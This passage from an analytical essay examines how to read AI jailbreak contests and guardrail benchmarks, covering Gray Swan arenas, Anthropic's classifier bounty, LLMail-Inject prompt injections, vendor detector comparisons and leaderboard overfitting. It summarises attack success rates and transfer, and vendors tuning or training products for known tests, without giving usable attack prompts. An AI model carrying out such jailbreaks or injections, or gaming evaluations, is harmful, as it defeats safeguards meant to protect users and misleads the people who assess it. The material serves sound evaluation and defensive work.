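Attackers differ greatly in skill. The leaderboard's top 100 attackers account for about 46,000 breaks, roughly three quarters of the total if Gray Swan counts breaks the same way for attackers and models. Five people tied at 924 breaks each, an average of 42 out of 44 behaviours on each model. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds in 14.5% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The overall rate is still 1.45%, but a randomly chosen attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of a break, compared with 77% if every attacker succeeded at the overall rate. One of the skilled attackers is almost certain to get a break in 100 attempts.

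Attackers also learn, because the instant verdicts let them adjust each attempt based on the last. In each of the four waves, one person broke every new behaviour on the top-ranked model within about four days.

A successful attack often works on other models and for other behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks on the more robust models usually transferred well to weaker ones, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. With small changes, one attack produced 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Many of the 62,000 breaks were therefore probably variations on a much smaller number of discoveries.

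Gray Swan counts a break only once per person, model and behaviour when it ranks attackers. If it applies the same rule to models, repeating a successful attack adds a chat to the total without adding a break, which lowers the model's published break rate.

The 77% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular attacker. It is too high for most novices and too low for experts and for novices who copy an expert's attack.

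### When nobody breaks the system

Suppose instead that n independent attempts have all failed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. After 100 failed attempts, the true rate could still be 3%, twice Claude's rate in the 2025 contest. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%.

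The bound applies only to the kind of attacker who took part. It doesn't hold if skilled attackers stay away or find a new attack a month later.

In a bounty programme for one of Anthropic's filters, participants sent the system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked on every target question. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below about one in 190,000. But Anthropic discloses in a footnote to its January 2026 paper on these filters that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The calculation was correct, but the sample did not include those experts or their tools.

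Some testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to break a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but that of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Effort can also vary by subject within a single model, so a claim that a model is "robust" needs to specify the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. FAR.AI expresses effort in dollars, and warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a model with no known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

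### Anthropic's public challenge

In the first trial of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one attempt, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, so up to 1.6% of similar people might have succeeded.

The public demonstration opened on 3 February 2025. Contestants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the filters, to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An AI grader compared each answer with one from an unprotected model. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

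The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and all four winners did so in the last two days. Only one winner used a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic considered another winner's jailbreak a borderline case. The company paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the other two winners.

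Four participants succeeded, or one if a break has to be universal. That is 1.2% or 0.3% of participants. Both figures are below the 1.6% that the first trial had not ruled out, so the public break did not really contradict the earlier result. The comparison is rough because the filters and questions had changed. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant total seems to leave out anyone who tried that level and failed.

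In its summary, Anthropic said the system had resisted attack for five of the seven days. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* said the filters "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. It would be equally accurate to say that four entrants beat the filters within a week, and that there was no prize for the first two days.

Anthropic published the breaks and reported its grader's mistakes. The grader had refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question, though correcting this would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes. Anthropic also pointed out that the contestants' task was easier than a real attacker's would be, because they received feedback from the grader on whether an answer was good enough and the filters stayed the same all week.

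#### What later versions showed

In January 2026 Anthropic compared four versions of the filters. It counted "high-risk" breaks, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This partly addresses Willison's objection to counting only universal jailbreaks.

| Version | Queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
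|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The rate fell by almost three quarters, but the counts are very small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average. If queries were independent, chance alone would produce one break or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The final version is probably better, but this comparison alone is not enough to show that.

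Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and giving contestants practice questions with the marking criteria. The better rewards and preparation should have helped the attackers, which makes the low final rate more impressive. The new questions might have helped either side. The final version blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the first, so the improvement did not come from refusing more requests.

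### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Software firms offered prizes for breaking their products long before AI challenges existed. Schneier (1998), writing in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, called such contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security". He argued that their rules are unfair, that nobody controls the quality of the analysis, and that the prizes rarely attract the best analysts. A product that survives a contest is therefore not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had one. One of his examples is FEAL, a 1980s encryption method. Nobody won the contest to break it, but cryptographers later broke it repeatedly.

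Schneier called such contests unfair because they restrict what attackers know and what counts as winning. A proper analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything except the secret key, and counts any weakness as a finding. AI challenges usually impose both restrictions. Limiting what attackers know matters less than it did in cryptography, since most people who attack a commercial chatbot cannot see its filters either. But organisers still define what counts as a break, as Anthropic did by requiring a universal jailbreak.

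Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or have all tried the same things. Modern platforms log every attempt, so organisers know far more than they did in 1998, though mostly about the number of attempts. In the 2025 agent contest, the researchers found large groups of nearly identical attacks. Anthropic excludes from its query counts anyone whose queries its filters blocked 5% of the time or less, because some people might have joined the programme to use the model for other purposes.

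Schneier's complaint about prize money still holds. He valued a competent analyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize covered two weeks' work, and the analyst had no guarantee of winning it. Anthropic's $55,000 came to about $15 for each hour contestants spent in February 2025, and all of it went to four entrants. At Schneier's rate, those hours would have cost $462,500. In the agent contest, Gray Swan paid 161 people, and the largest total among the top ten was $9,262 for a month.

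But he also said that analysts work for prestige and prefer systems that are interesting or widely used. The leading AI models are both. Gray Swan's offer of fast-tracked job interviews may have mattered more to some contestants than the prize money. The best contestants in 2025 were clearly skilled, so this part of the argument is weaker for a well-known model than for an obscure company's filter.

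A narrower version of Schneier's conclusion still holds. A confirmed break is strong evidence of a weakness, whatever the attackers' motives, but a contest without one is only weak evidence of security. That evidence is better when the organisers publish the number of attempts and say who made them. Schneier allowed a few exceptions, including a contest run by his own firm, Counterpane Systems, which offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its encryption method Twofish. The design was public, and the contest had no fixed definition of success.

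### Who decides what counts as a break

The AI Village ran a similar challenge at DEF CON in 2024. Contestants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with guardrails from the same institute. They had to find flaws not mentioned in the model card, a public description of a model's abilities and limitations. The winner of the prize for best single submission described the event for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

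A single bad answer did not show a flaw, because the card's claims were statistical. One was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A model that refuses exactly 95% will answer two or more of 20 such questions about a quarter of the time, so two bad answers in 20 prove little. It would give 20 or more bad answers in 200, the same proportion, well under 1% of the time. This is presumably why the organisers asked for hundreds of samples when they added a harder tier on the second day.

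A panel of judges had a lot of discretion in deciding which reports qualified. They told the eventual winner that the entry was close to earning a larger reward but needed 20 different prompts. The winning report showed that OLMo gave legal advice and invented legal documents, and the model card now warns against relying on the model for professional advice, which is good for users. But when judges coach contestants, the number of accepted reports partly reflects how much help the judges gave.

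The judges struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so from the second day submissions had to be in English. That was understandable, but it excluded other languages, where guardrails are often weak, as the Khmer result in Singapore's contest suggests.

Another drawback of measuring a model against its developer's own claims is that contestants have little to disprove when the developer makes few claims. The DEF CON judges avoided this problem by treating the card's failure to mention legal advice as a flaw in itself.

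Without a panel, the affected companies may argue about the definition afterwards. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with no known universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a narrower method, and Miami Herald (2026) reports that they took it to the US Commerce Department. The department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals and users outside the United States from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and they were offline for 19 days.

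Anthropic called the finding an edge case that involved only routine defensive work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Nobody had broken the model by the standard of Anthropic's own 2025 challenge, but the Commerce Department evidently used a different standard. The new filter added as a repair also blocked harmless requests more often during everyday programming.

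Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common framework for jailbreaks. Shared definitions would make results easier to compare, but all four companies sell AI models and would benefit from a standard that their own products can meet.

### Who sets the difficulty

In the 2025 agent contest, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%, for an overall rate of 12.7%. With the same models, an even split of sessions between the two attack types would have raised the overall rate to 16.4%.

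Success rates from different contests are hard to compare. Attacks on Anthropic's best model succeeded 1.45% of the time in this contest and 0.5% of the time in the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The newer model may well be more secure, but the scenarios and the definition of success had also changed. Rankings within a single contest are more reliable, since every model faces much the same tasks.

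The contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025 shows how organisers can read too much into the difficulty they have set. Only about a third of active players solved the last task, which had several layers of protection. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (Bozdemir and Bertollo) concluded that "layered defenses still win".

The percentages depend on who counts as a player. Bozdemir and colleagues defined an active player as someone who had solved at least one task, so the 98% success rate on the first task means only that almost everyone who solved anything solved the easiest task. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved it. The 74 people who solved the last task were 15% of those who registered, 34% of active players, and 44% of the 170 who opened it. The other 47 active players never opened it, so their not solving it isn't evidence that the defences worked.

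Seventy-four players beat the defence within ten days, so its result would not reassure a bank. The organisers rated the task only "medium". The task also differed from the others in its scenario and required steps, so something other than the extra layers may have made it harder. To find out, the organisers would have to give similar players the same task with one, two and three layers.

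## Baselines and comparisons chosen by a vendor

A baseline is the product, model or setting that a tester compares an entry against. Firms that sell guardrails often publish such comparisons, but they usually choose the baseline themselves.

### What makes a baseline fair

A fair baseline is the current version of the best alternative a buyer could realistically choose. The tester sets it up as carefully as the vendor's product and uses test items that favor neither. A vendor can depart from this standard in several ways while still reporting every number accurately.

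A vendor can skew a comparison by leaving out the strongest rival, which may not be a guardrail product. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested defences against prompt injections hidden in legal contracts. Two general-purpose Claude models, given short instructions for spotting attacks, caught about four times the share of attacks that the best dedicated guardrails did, with fewer false alarms. A vendor that compares its filter only with other filters will not discover this. General-purpose models do not always do better, though. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used two much smaller ones, which caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on AI agents, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did.

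Settings can affect a detector's results as much as the choice of product. One detector in Liu's study accepts a label for the source of its input. It wrongly flagged 85.6% of harmless customer-service records with a generic label, but only 4.4% with the correct one. A vendor that didn't read a rival's manual closely could make the rival's product appear much less accurate than it is.

Most guardrails give each input a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard, a downloadable detector, caught roughly 74% of the attacks at its default threshold but also flagged 20% of the harmless inputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. A vendor could accurately report either detection rate.

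The choice of test items can also change a ranking substantially, so a vendor that chooses the test can often determine whether its product wins. With false positives held at 1%, PIGuard ranked first of 15 detectors on the BIPIA benchmark, whose material PIGuard's makers had used in training, but thirteenth on the AgentDojo benchmark. Across all 15 detectors, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

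A detector's results depend on which harmless items it is tested on. One detector from the security company Protect AI flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of the harmless data that agents received from their tools in AgentDojo. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a filter called LLM Guard on harmless prompts containing suspicious-looking language. At a threshold that kept false positives to 1%, the filter caught none of the attacks.

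### What false alarms cost a buyer

Suppose a company's AI assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are attacks. Guardrail A catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. Guardrail B catches 85% and wrongly blocks 0.5%.

| | Attacks caught (of 100) | Attacks missed | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of blocked requests that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
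| Guardrail B | 85 | 15 | About 50 | 63% |

A would rank first on a test containing only attacks. In use, A stops ten more attacks than B but blocks about 445 more harmless requests. A buyer should therefore prefer B if a missed attack does less than about 45 times as much harm as a false alarm. The school with the homework helper would probably choose B, because a missed attack means that the helper writes one essay a pupil should have written. A bank whose assistant can transfer money might well choose A.

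The break-even point depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of requests that are attacks, A catches extra attacks equal to 0.10p of all requests and wrongly blocks extra harmless requests equal to 0.045(1 − p). A is the better choice only if a missed attack does more than 0.45(1 − p)/p times as much harm as a false alarm. That threshold is about 4 when 10% of requests are attacks and about 450 when 0.1% are. In an attack-only test, p is 1 and the threshold is zero, so A looks better however harmful false alarms are.

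False alarms disrupt agents more because a single task can involve many checks. If an agent reads ten harmless documents during a task and the errors are independent, A interrupts 40% of tasks and B about 5%. In Liu's AgentDojo test, the Protect AI detector's false alarms would have stopped 69% of tasks.

A and B could also be the same product at two different thresholds, in which case ranking them would be meaningless. The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate and compare how many attacks each product catches. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do something close to this in *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector. They criticise other evaluations for not disclosing thresholds, and where a rival has published a false positive rate, they adjust their own detector to match it. They take the rivals' scores from publications rather than rerunning the products. They also admit that choosing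 the threshold on the same items they then score slightly inflates their detector's results. Overall, they aim for a 1% false positive rate, because operators report that users start ignoring or bypassing a detector above roughly that level. In the example, even a 1% rate would mean 99 false alarms, about one for every attack.

### Ranking one's own product

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Lakera. Li, Li and colleagues work for the Beijing company that makes DKnownAI Guard. They drew 1,018 items at random from eight public datasets, whose creators had labelled every item as malicious or harmful. The company then reviewed each item, kept 852 as harmful and relabelled 166 as harmless.

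| Product | Harmful items caught (of 852) | Harmless items blocked (of 166) | What counted as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) | Any of three alerts |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) | High-confidence detections only |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) | Any filter, at an unstated strength |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) | Any detected attack, or harmful content of any severity above zero |

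DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, though its lead over the runner-up was tiny on each. It caught ten more harmful items than Lakera Guard, which could easily be chance unless the two products missed mostly the same items. It blocked one fewer harmless item than the AWS product. Its nine-percentage-point lead over AWS in catching harmful items is too large to be luck.

The labels are a bigger concern. If the reviewers had left two more items labelled as harmful, AWS could have had the fewest false alarms. The company that ran the comparison lists the relabelling as a step before it ran the products, which leaves less room for deliberate favouritism. But a company's view of what counts as harmful presumably shapes both its product and its labels, so its guardrail would tend to agree with its reviewers even if they were honest.

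The blocking rules differed between the rival products. Li and colleagues counted only Lakera's high-confidence detections, which would have lowered both its catches and its false alarms. Lakera needed only 11 more catches to rank first in detection, and a looser rule might have supplied them. They counted even Azure's mildest findings as blocks, but Azure still caught the fewest harmful items, so its weak detection is hard to blame on the settings.

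All 166 harmless items came from collections of attacks, so they were borderline cases, and the false positive rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, attributing low scores on harmless items to the difficulty of the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves". Yet they conclude that Azure's score "reflects a common deficiency in current security guardrails". One of the eight datasets also concentrates on attack patterns specific to Chinese, where a Beijing company may have an edge, and the paper doesn't report results for each dataset separately.

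An outsider could run a similar test by downloading the datasets, paying for the four products and applying the published blocking rules. They couldn't repeat the original test exactly, because the report doesn't list the sampled items or their new labels.

### Leaving one's own product out

A vendor can avoid favoring its own product in a comparison by leaving it out. The security company Palo Alto Networks did this in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by its threat research team, Unit 42. The team tested the guardrails of three large, unnamed cloud platforms on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, using the same language model on each platform and setting every filter to its strictest level. Applying the study's input-filter results to the 10,000 requests in the earlier example gives the following figures.

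| Platform | Attacks caught in the study | Harmless prompts blocked in the study | Attacks caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 53 | 10 |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 91 | 59 |
| Platform 3 | 93% | 13.1% | 93 | 1,297 |

If Unit 42 had tested only jailbreaks, Platform 3 would have come first by two prompts out of 123. The results on the harmless prompts show that almost any buyer should prefer Platform 2. Unit 42 deserves credit for including so many of these prompts.

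However, the size of Platform 3's false-alarm problem depends on the test. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were on maths questions, which some companies' customers would never ask. The strictest setting also means something different on each platform. Unit 42 chose it to give each product its best chance of catching attacks, and Platform 3 might have blocked far fewer harmless prompts at a looser setting.

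Unit 42 also counted the jailbreaks that the filters blocked separately from those that the model refused. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, and these refusals should not count as guardrail successes. The output filters on Platforms 1, 2 and 3 stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14. If refusals and blocks had been counted together, all three platforms would have appeared to stop at least 95% of the jailbreaks.

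Some of the counts do not add up. Unit 42 says that Platform 1's input filter blocked 65 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven of the 123 unaccounted for. Even if the filter had blocked all seven, its detection rate would be only 59%, so the ranking would not change.

Palo Alto Networks benefits from the study because the article describes the failures of the cloud platforms' built-in protection and recommends the company's own products at the beginning and end. It gives no evidence that those products would have done better. The article withholds the platforms' names, which spares them embarrassment but prevents buyers from using the ranking and makes it hard for the platforms to dispute it. An outsider can get most of the prompts from the public collections that Unit 42 names, but would have to guess which platforms to test. The results date from before 10 March 2025, so they are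 a poor guide to current products.

Lakera took a similar approach with b3, a benchmark it developed with two researchers from UK AISI. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 34 language models that could power an AI agent, but no guardrail products. They recruited 947 people to attack ten simulated agents in a game, which produced 194,331 different attacks. They kept the 210 that worked best on average against the seven models in the game and ran them on all 34. Each model's score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the attacks succeeded.

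This method of selecting attacks may disadvantage the seven models from the game, because players had tailored their attacks to those models. The top three places went to versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not among the seven. However, Bazinska and colleagues tried other ways of selecting attacks and found that the ranking changed little.

Bazinska and colleagues disclose that, as in the Artificial Analysis index, closed models kept their developers' filters while downloadable models had none. They also say they did not measure usefulness.

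Like other security firms, Lakera gains when models look unsafe, but the study provides no evidence that Lakera Guard would help. UK AISI's involvement offers reassurance about the method. Outsiders can repeat the procedure with the public code, but they cannot check the published ranking because Lakera withheld the 210 strongest attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. The public attacks are much weaker, with an average score of 0.18 compared with 0.56 for the withheld ones.

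### Organisers who supply the defence

In some challenges the organiser builds or owns the defence that contestants attack. This gives it control over both sides of the comparison.

#### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject

Contestants in LLMail-Inject emailed prompt injections to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an email its user hadn't requested. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases, the second in March and April 2025.

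The defences in the LLMail-Inject challenge included a language-model judge, Microsoft's commercial classifier Prompt Shield, and TaskTracker, a research method that several organisers had helped invent. TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity that suggest the model has drifted from the user's task. The challenge included no rival company's guardrail. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) say they used Prompt Shield partly because the downloadable alternatives had higher false positive rates at the time.

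Microsoft's commercial classifier did worst of the three detectors. The organisers later replayed 25,323 emails from the first phase that had made the assistant call its email tool, whether or not a defence had caught them. The original classifier detected 60% of them and an updated version 68%, compared with 76% to 95% for different versions of TaskTracker and 99.4% for the language-model judge. During the contest, teams that beat the classifier needed an average of 89 attempts before their first success, and those that beat the judge needed 506. The judge costs much more to run, so the classifier might still be reasonable for a company that screens millions of emails.

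Microsoft deserves credit for publishing this result and for how it handled false alarms. During the contest, the organisers set every classifier to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. In the replay, no detector flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails. If these were the same 300 synthetic emails the organisers used to set up the contest, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule.

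The second phase's result was more flattering, with no submission beating all the defences together when they protected GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models. But Microsoft had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions and several other defences at once, so nobody can tell which change helped, as Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge.

Outsiders can check much of this because Microsoft released the emails, the contest software and every defence except its commercial classifier. For that classifier, it released the verdict on each submission, so anyone can recalculate the detection rates, but they cannot run that version of the classifier on new emails.

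#### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon built the model that all five defending teams had to use. Attacking teams could have studied the inner workings of an existing downloadable model, and *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* explains that a common starting point also made the comparison between teams fair. The model was "helpful-only", meaning that Amazon had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. The results therefore show how much each team improved a deliberately unprotected model, not how safe Amazon's commercial Nova models are.

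Amazon penalised over-refusal by multiplying every team's defence success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness, expressed as a share of the original model's. In the first tournament, one team resisted 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of the model's usefulness. Its score fell to 27.1, below that of a team that resisted just 50.3% of attacks but kept all the usefulness. If Amazon had multiplied by usefulness only once, the more cautious team would have scored 65.0 and finished third instead of fourth.

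Amazon also supplied CodeGuru, the software that determined whether a defender had written insecure code. Human experts hired through another company decided whether a defender had helped with a cyberattack. By the third tournament, CodeGuru identified about 85% of the successful attacks. Any insecure code it missed would not have counted as a successful attack.

None of this gave Amazon an obvious advantage over a competitor, because no competitor's model took part in the tournaments. When Amazon compared its contest model with ten public ones on a standard coding test, it included three that scored higher. However, outsiders would find the challenge hard to check, because Amazon restricted the model to the contest and hid the teams' names in the tournament results.

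### The case for vendor-made benchmarks

The best argument for letting vendors make benchmarks is that they have large sets of realistic attacks, while independent researchers often have only small public collections of fixed ones. Attacks on Meta's SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time on some earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the time when Microsoft replayed emails from LLMail-Inject. Hundreds of people wrote those emails over several months, adapting to real defences, and few university departments could afford to organise that.

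Vendors can also test products that outsiders cannot access, and test them earlier. Microsoft could put its updated classifier into a contest as soon as it was ready. Liu's independent study left out commercial products available only through an online service, and one developer Liu approached did not grant access to its detector. Liu also points out that attackers who adapted to the detectors would have lowered every detection rate in the study.

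These are good reasons for vendors to supply attacks and early access, but they don't justify letting a vendor choose the competing products, relabel the test items or set the blocking thresholds. An outside tester could do all of that with the vendor's data. Where secrecy makes that impossible, the vendor can at least publish each product's result on every item, as Microsoft did for its classifier.

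Buyers can also do some of the testing themselves. In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms on one set of agent data tended to do so on the other (rank correlation 0.67), but their success at catching attacks was much less consistent between the two sets (0.28). A company can easily measure false alarms by running a few guardrails on a week of its own harmless traffic. It is much less likely to have a good supply of attacks, so it most needs the vendors' data to judge how well guardrails catch them.

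## Optimising a product for known test conditions

A vendor that does not control a comparison can still prepare its product for the test, and customers often benefit. If a contest reveals a weakness in a school's homework helper, for example, everyone should want the developer to fix it. But preparation distorts a result when it raises the score without improving the product that people buy.

### Four kinds of preparation

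Suppose a firm sells a guardrail for homework helpers, and 30 of the 100 attacks in last year's contest got past it. The firm has four ways to do better this year.

The firm can fix the weaknesses that the attacks revealed. If its guardrail handled long conversations badly, for example, the firm can improve how the guardrail handles them in general.

The vendor can train the guardrail on the 100 attacks themselves. The guardrail will then recognise those attacks and perhaps some close variations. This is a common cause of overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of particular examples instead of a general pattern.

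A vendor can tune its product's settings for the challenge. If the scoring gives few points for answering harmless requests, the strictest threshold scores best, even though most schools would not tolerate the false alarms.

Or it can enter something other than the product it sells, such as a version with a second, expensive model that checks every reply.

To tell these apart, it helps to check whether the gain carries over to attacks the firm has not seen, and to customers' installations with the settings they actually use.

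| Preparation | Gain on unseen attacks | Gain for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing weaknesses | Yes, if the repair is general | Yes, once the firm ships it |
| Training on the test items | Little or none | Little or none, even if the firm ships the trained version |
| Tuning settings for the event | Often | Only for customers who choose the same settings |
| Entering a different product | Often | None |

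A customer can rely on an improved score only if the answer to both questions is yes. Both can be answered without establishing the firm's motives, which is useful because firms can train on test items by accident when public collections of attacks end up in their training data.

### Harder cases

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner lab all the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable models. They plan to repeat the contest about every three months with new scenarios. A lab that trains on the old attacks before the next contest is doing what the organisers hoped. The next round will have new tasks and human attackers who can adapt, so a better result there would mostly reflect a real improvement.

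Gray Swan also offers to test models on its benchmark of 2,679 attacks from the contest. A partner lab already has the attacks that came from its own models. If it trained on them, its score on that part of the benchmark could reflect memorisation alone. The same training could therefore count as repairing a weakness if the lab next took a different test, but as training on the test items if it took this benchmark.

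The data-sharing arrangement may also be unfair to rivals outside it. They have less data to learn from, so the next ranking will partly measure access to data. But the lab's customers still get a safer model.

Another firm might enter its guardrail at the strictest setting, say so, and sell the same setting to anyone who wants it. The result is accurate for a bank that uses the strict setting but misleading for a school that keeps the default. The firm could solve this by publishing results for both settings, with their false positive rates.

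A firm might also enter a version it plans to release next month. The result doesn't apply to the version customers use now, but it becomes useful if the firm then releases exactly the version it entered. Readers need the version number to check whether it did.

### How feedback leaks a hidden test

Keeping test items secret stops a firm from training on them directly. It does not stop information from leaking out through the scores.

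Suppose a hidden test contains 100 attacks. A guardrail reliably catches 50 of them and always misses 10. The other 40 are borderline, so whether it catches each one depends on chance, and it currently catches 20. Its score is 70, and it would also catch about 70% of new attacks of the same kind.

Before each submission, the team now makes a small random change that amounts to a new coin toss on one borderline attack. It keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it if the score falls, so the score can only go up. On average, the score reaches 79 after 50 submissions and 84 after 100. The guardrail still catches about 70% of fresh attacks, because the changes the team kept happen to suit just the borderline attacks in this test.

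Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated the problem using only random guesses. They simulated a contest like those on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The contest had 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. They submitted lists of random answers, kept those that scored at least 50%, and combined them by majority vote. The combined list beat chance on the leaderboard but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000 questions.

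The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. A rough calculation suggests that 400 random lists would produce a public score of about 57%.

Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores. It also reserves some test items for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt point out that holding these items back protects the final ranking but leaves the public leaderboard open to inflation.

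### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder mechanism, publishes less information about scores. It stores each team's best published score. When a team submits a new version that beats this score by more than a set margin, the mechanism rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

With a margin of five points, the team in the example can no longer make steady progress. A change that raises the true test score to 71 and a change that lowers it to 69 both produce the reply "70", so the team cannot tell which to keep. Tossing the coin again for all 40 borderline attacks at once still gives the team about a 4% chance of catching at least 76 attacks in total, which would usually raise the published score to 75. The next step up requires at least 81, which has a chance of about one in 3,000.

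The Ladder leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of five points, a score between 0 and 100 can rise only about 20 times, however often the team submits, and this limits how much the team can learn about the hidden items. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score after k submissions on n hidden items is very likely to stay below a constant times (log k/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k/n). Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 can therefore multiply the ordinary error by ten, but it raises the Ladder's limit by about a quarter.

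This approach misses small but real improvements, and organisers need eight times as many test items to halve the limit on the error. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that uses a test of statistical significance to set the margin automatically.

Frequent submissions do not always lead to overfitting. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams through the Ladder, the ranking was almost the same as the original. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

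The simplest form of the mechanism assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a team holds, so the test would need 30 times as many items if a team had 30 accounts.

#### Why the guarantee does not cover human attackers

Blum and Hardt assume that the test items are a random sample from a fixed population, and prove that a team's published score will be close to the score it would get on the whole population. Human attackers study the guardrail and look for more of whatever it misses, so their attacks are not a random sample from a fixed population.

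Although the Ladder stops vendors from adapting to the test, attackers can still adapt to the product. In the example, a contestant who finds one of the attacks that the guardrail always misses will send ten more like it. The organisers could run the Ladder perfectly, publish an accurate score of 70, and still see the guardrail fail on the first afternoon of a public contest.

### Baidu and the ImageNet server

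The best-known case of excessive feedback came a few months after Blum and Hardt's paper. ImageNet was a leading test of image recognition. Programs sorted 100,000 hidden images into 1,000 categories, and research teams could send their answers to a server, which returned a score.

In May 2015 the Chinese technology company Baidu announced a record in image classification. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.82% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. By that measure, people made errors on about 5.1% of images.

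In its first public notice about the case, ImageNet (2015) quoted the rule on the server's page: "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". In a second notice, ImageNet reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a period in which the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

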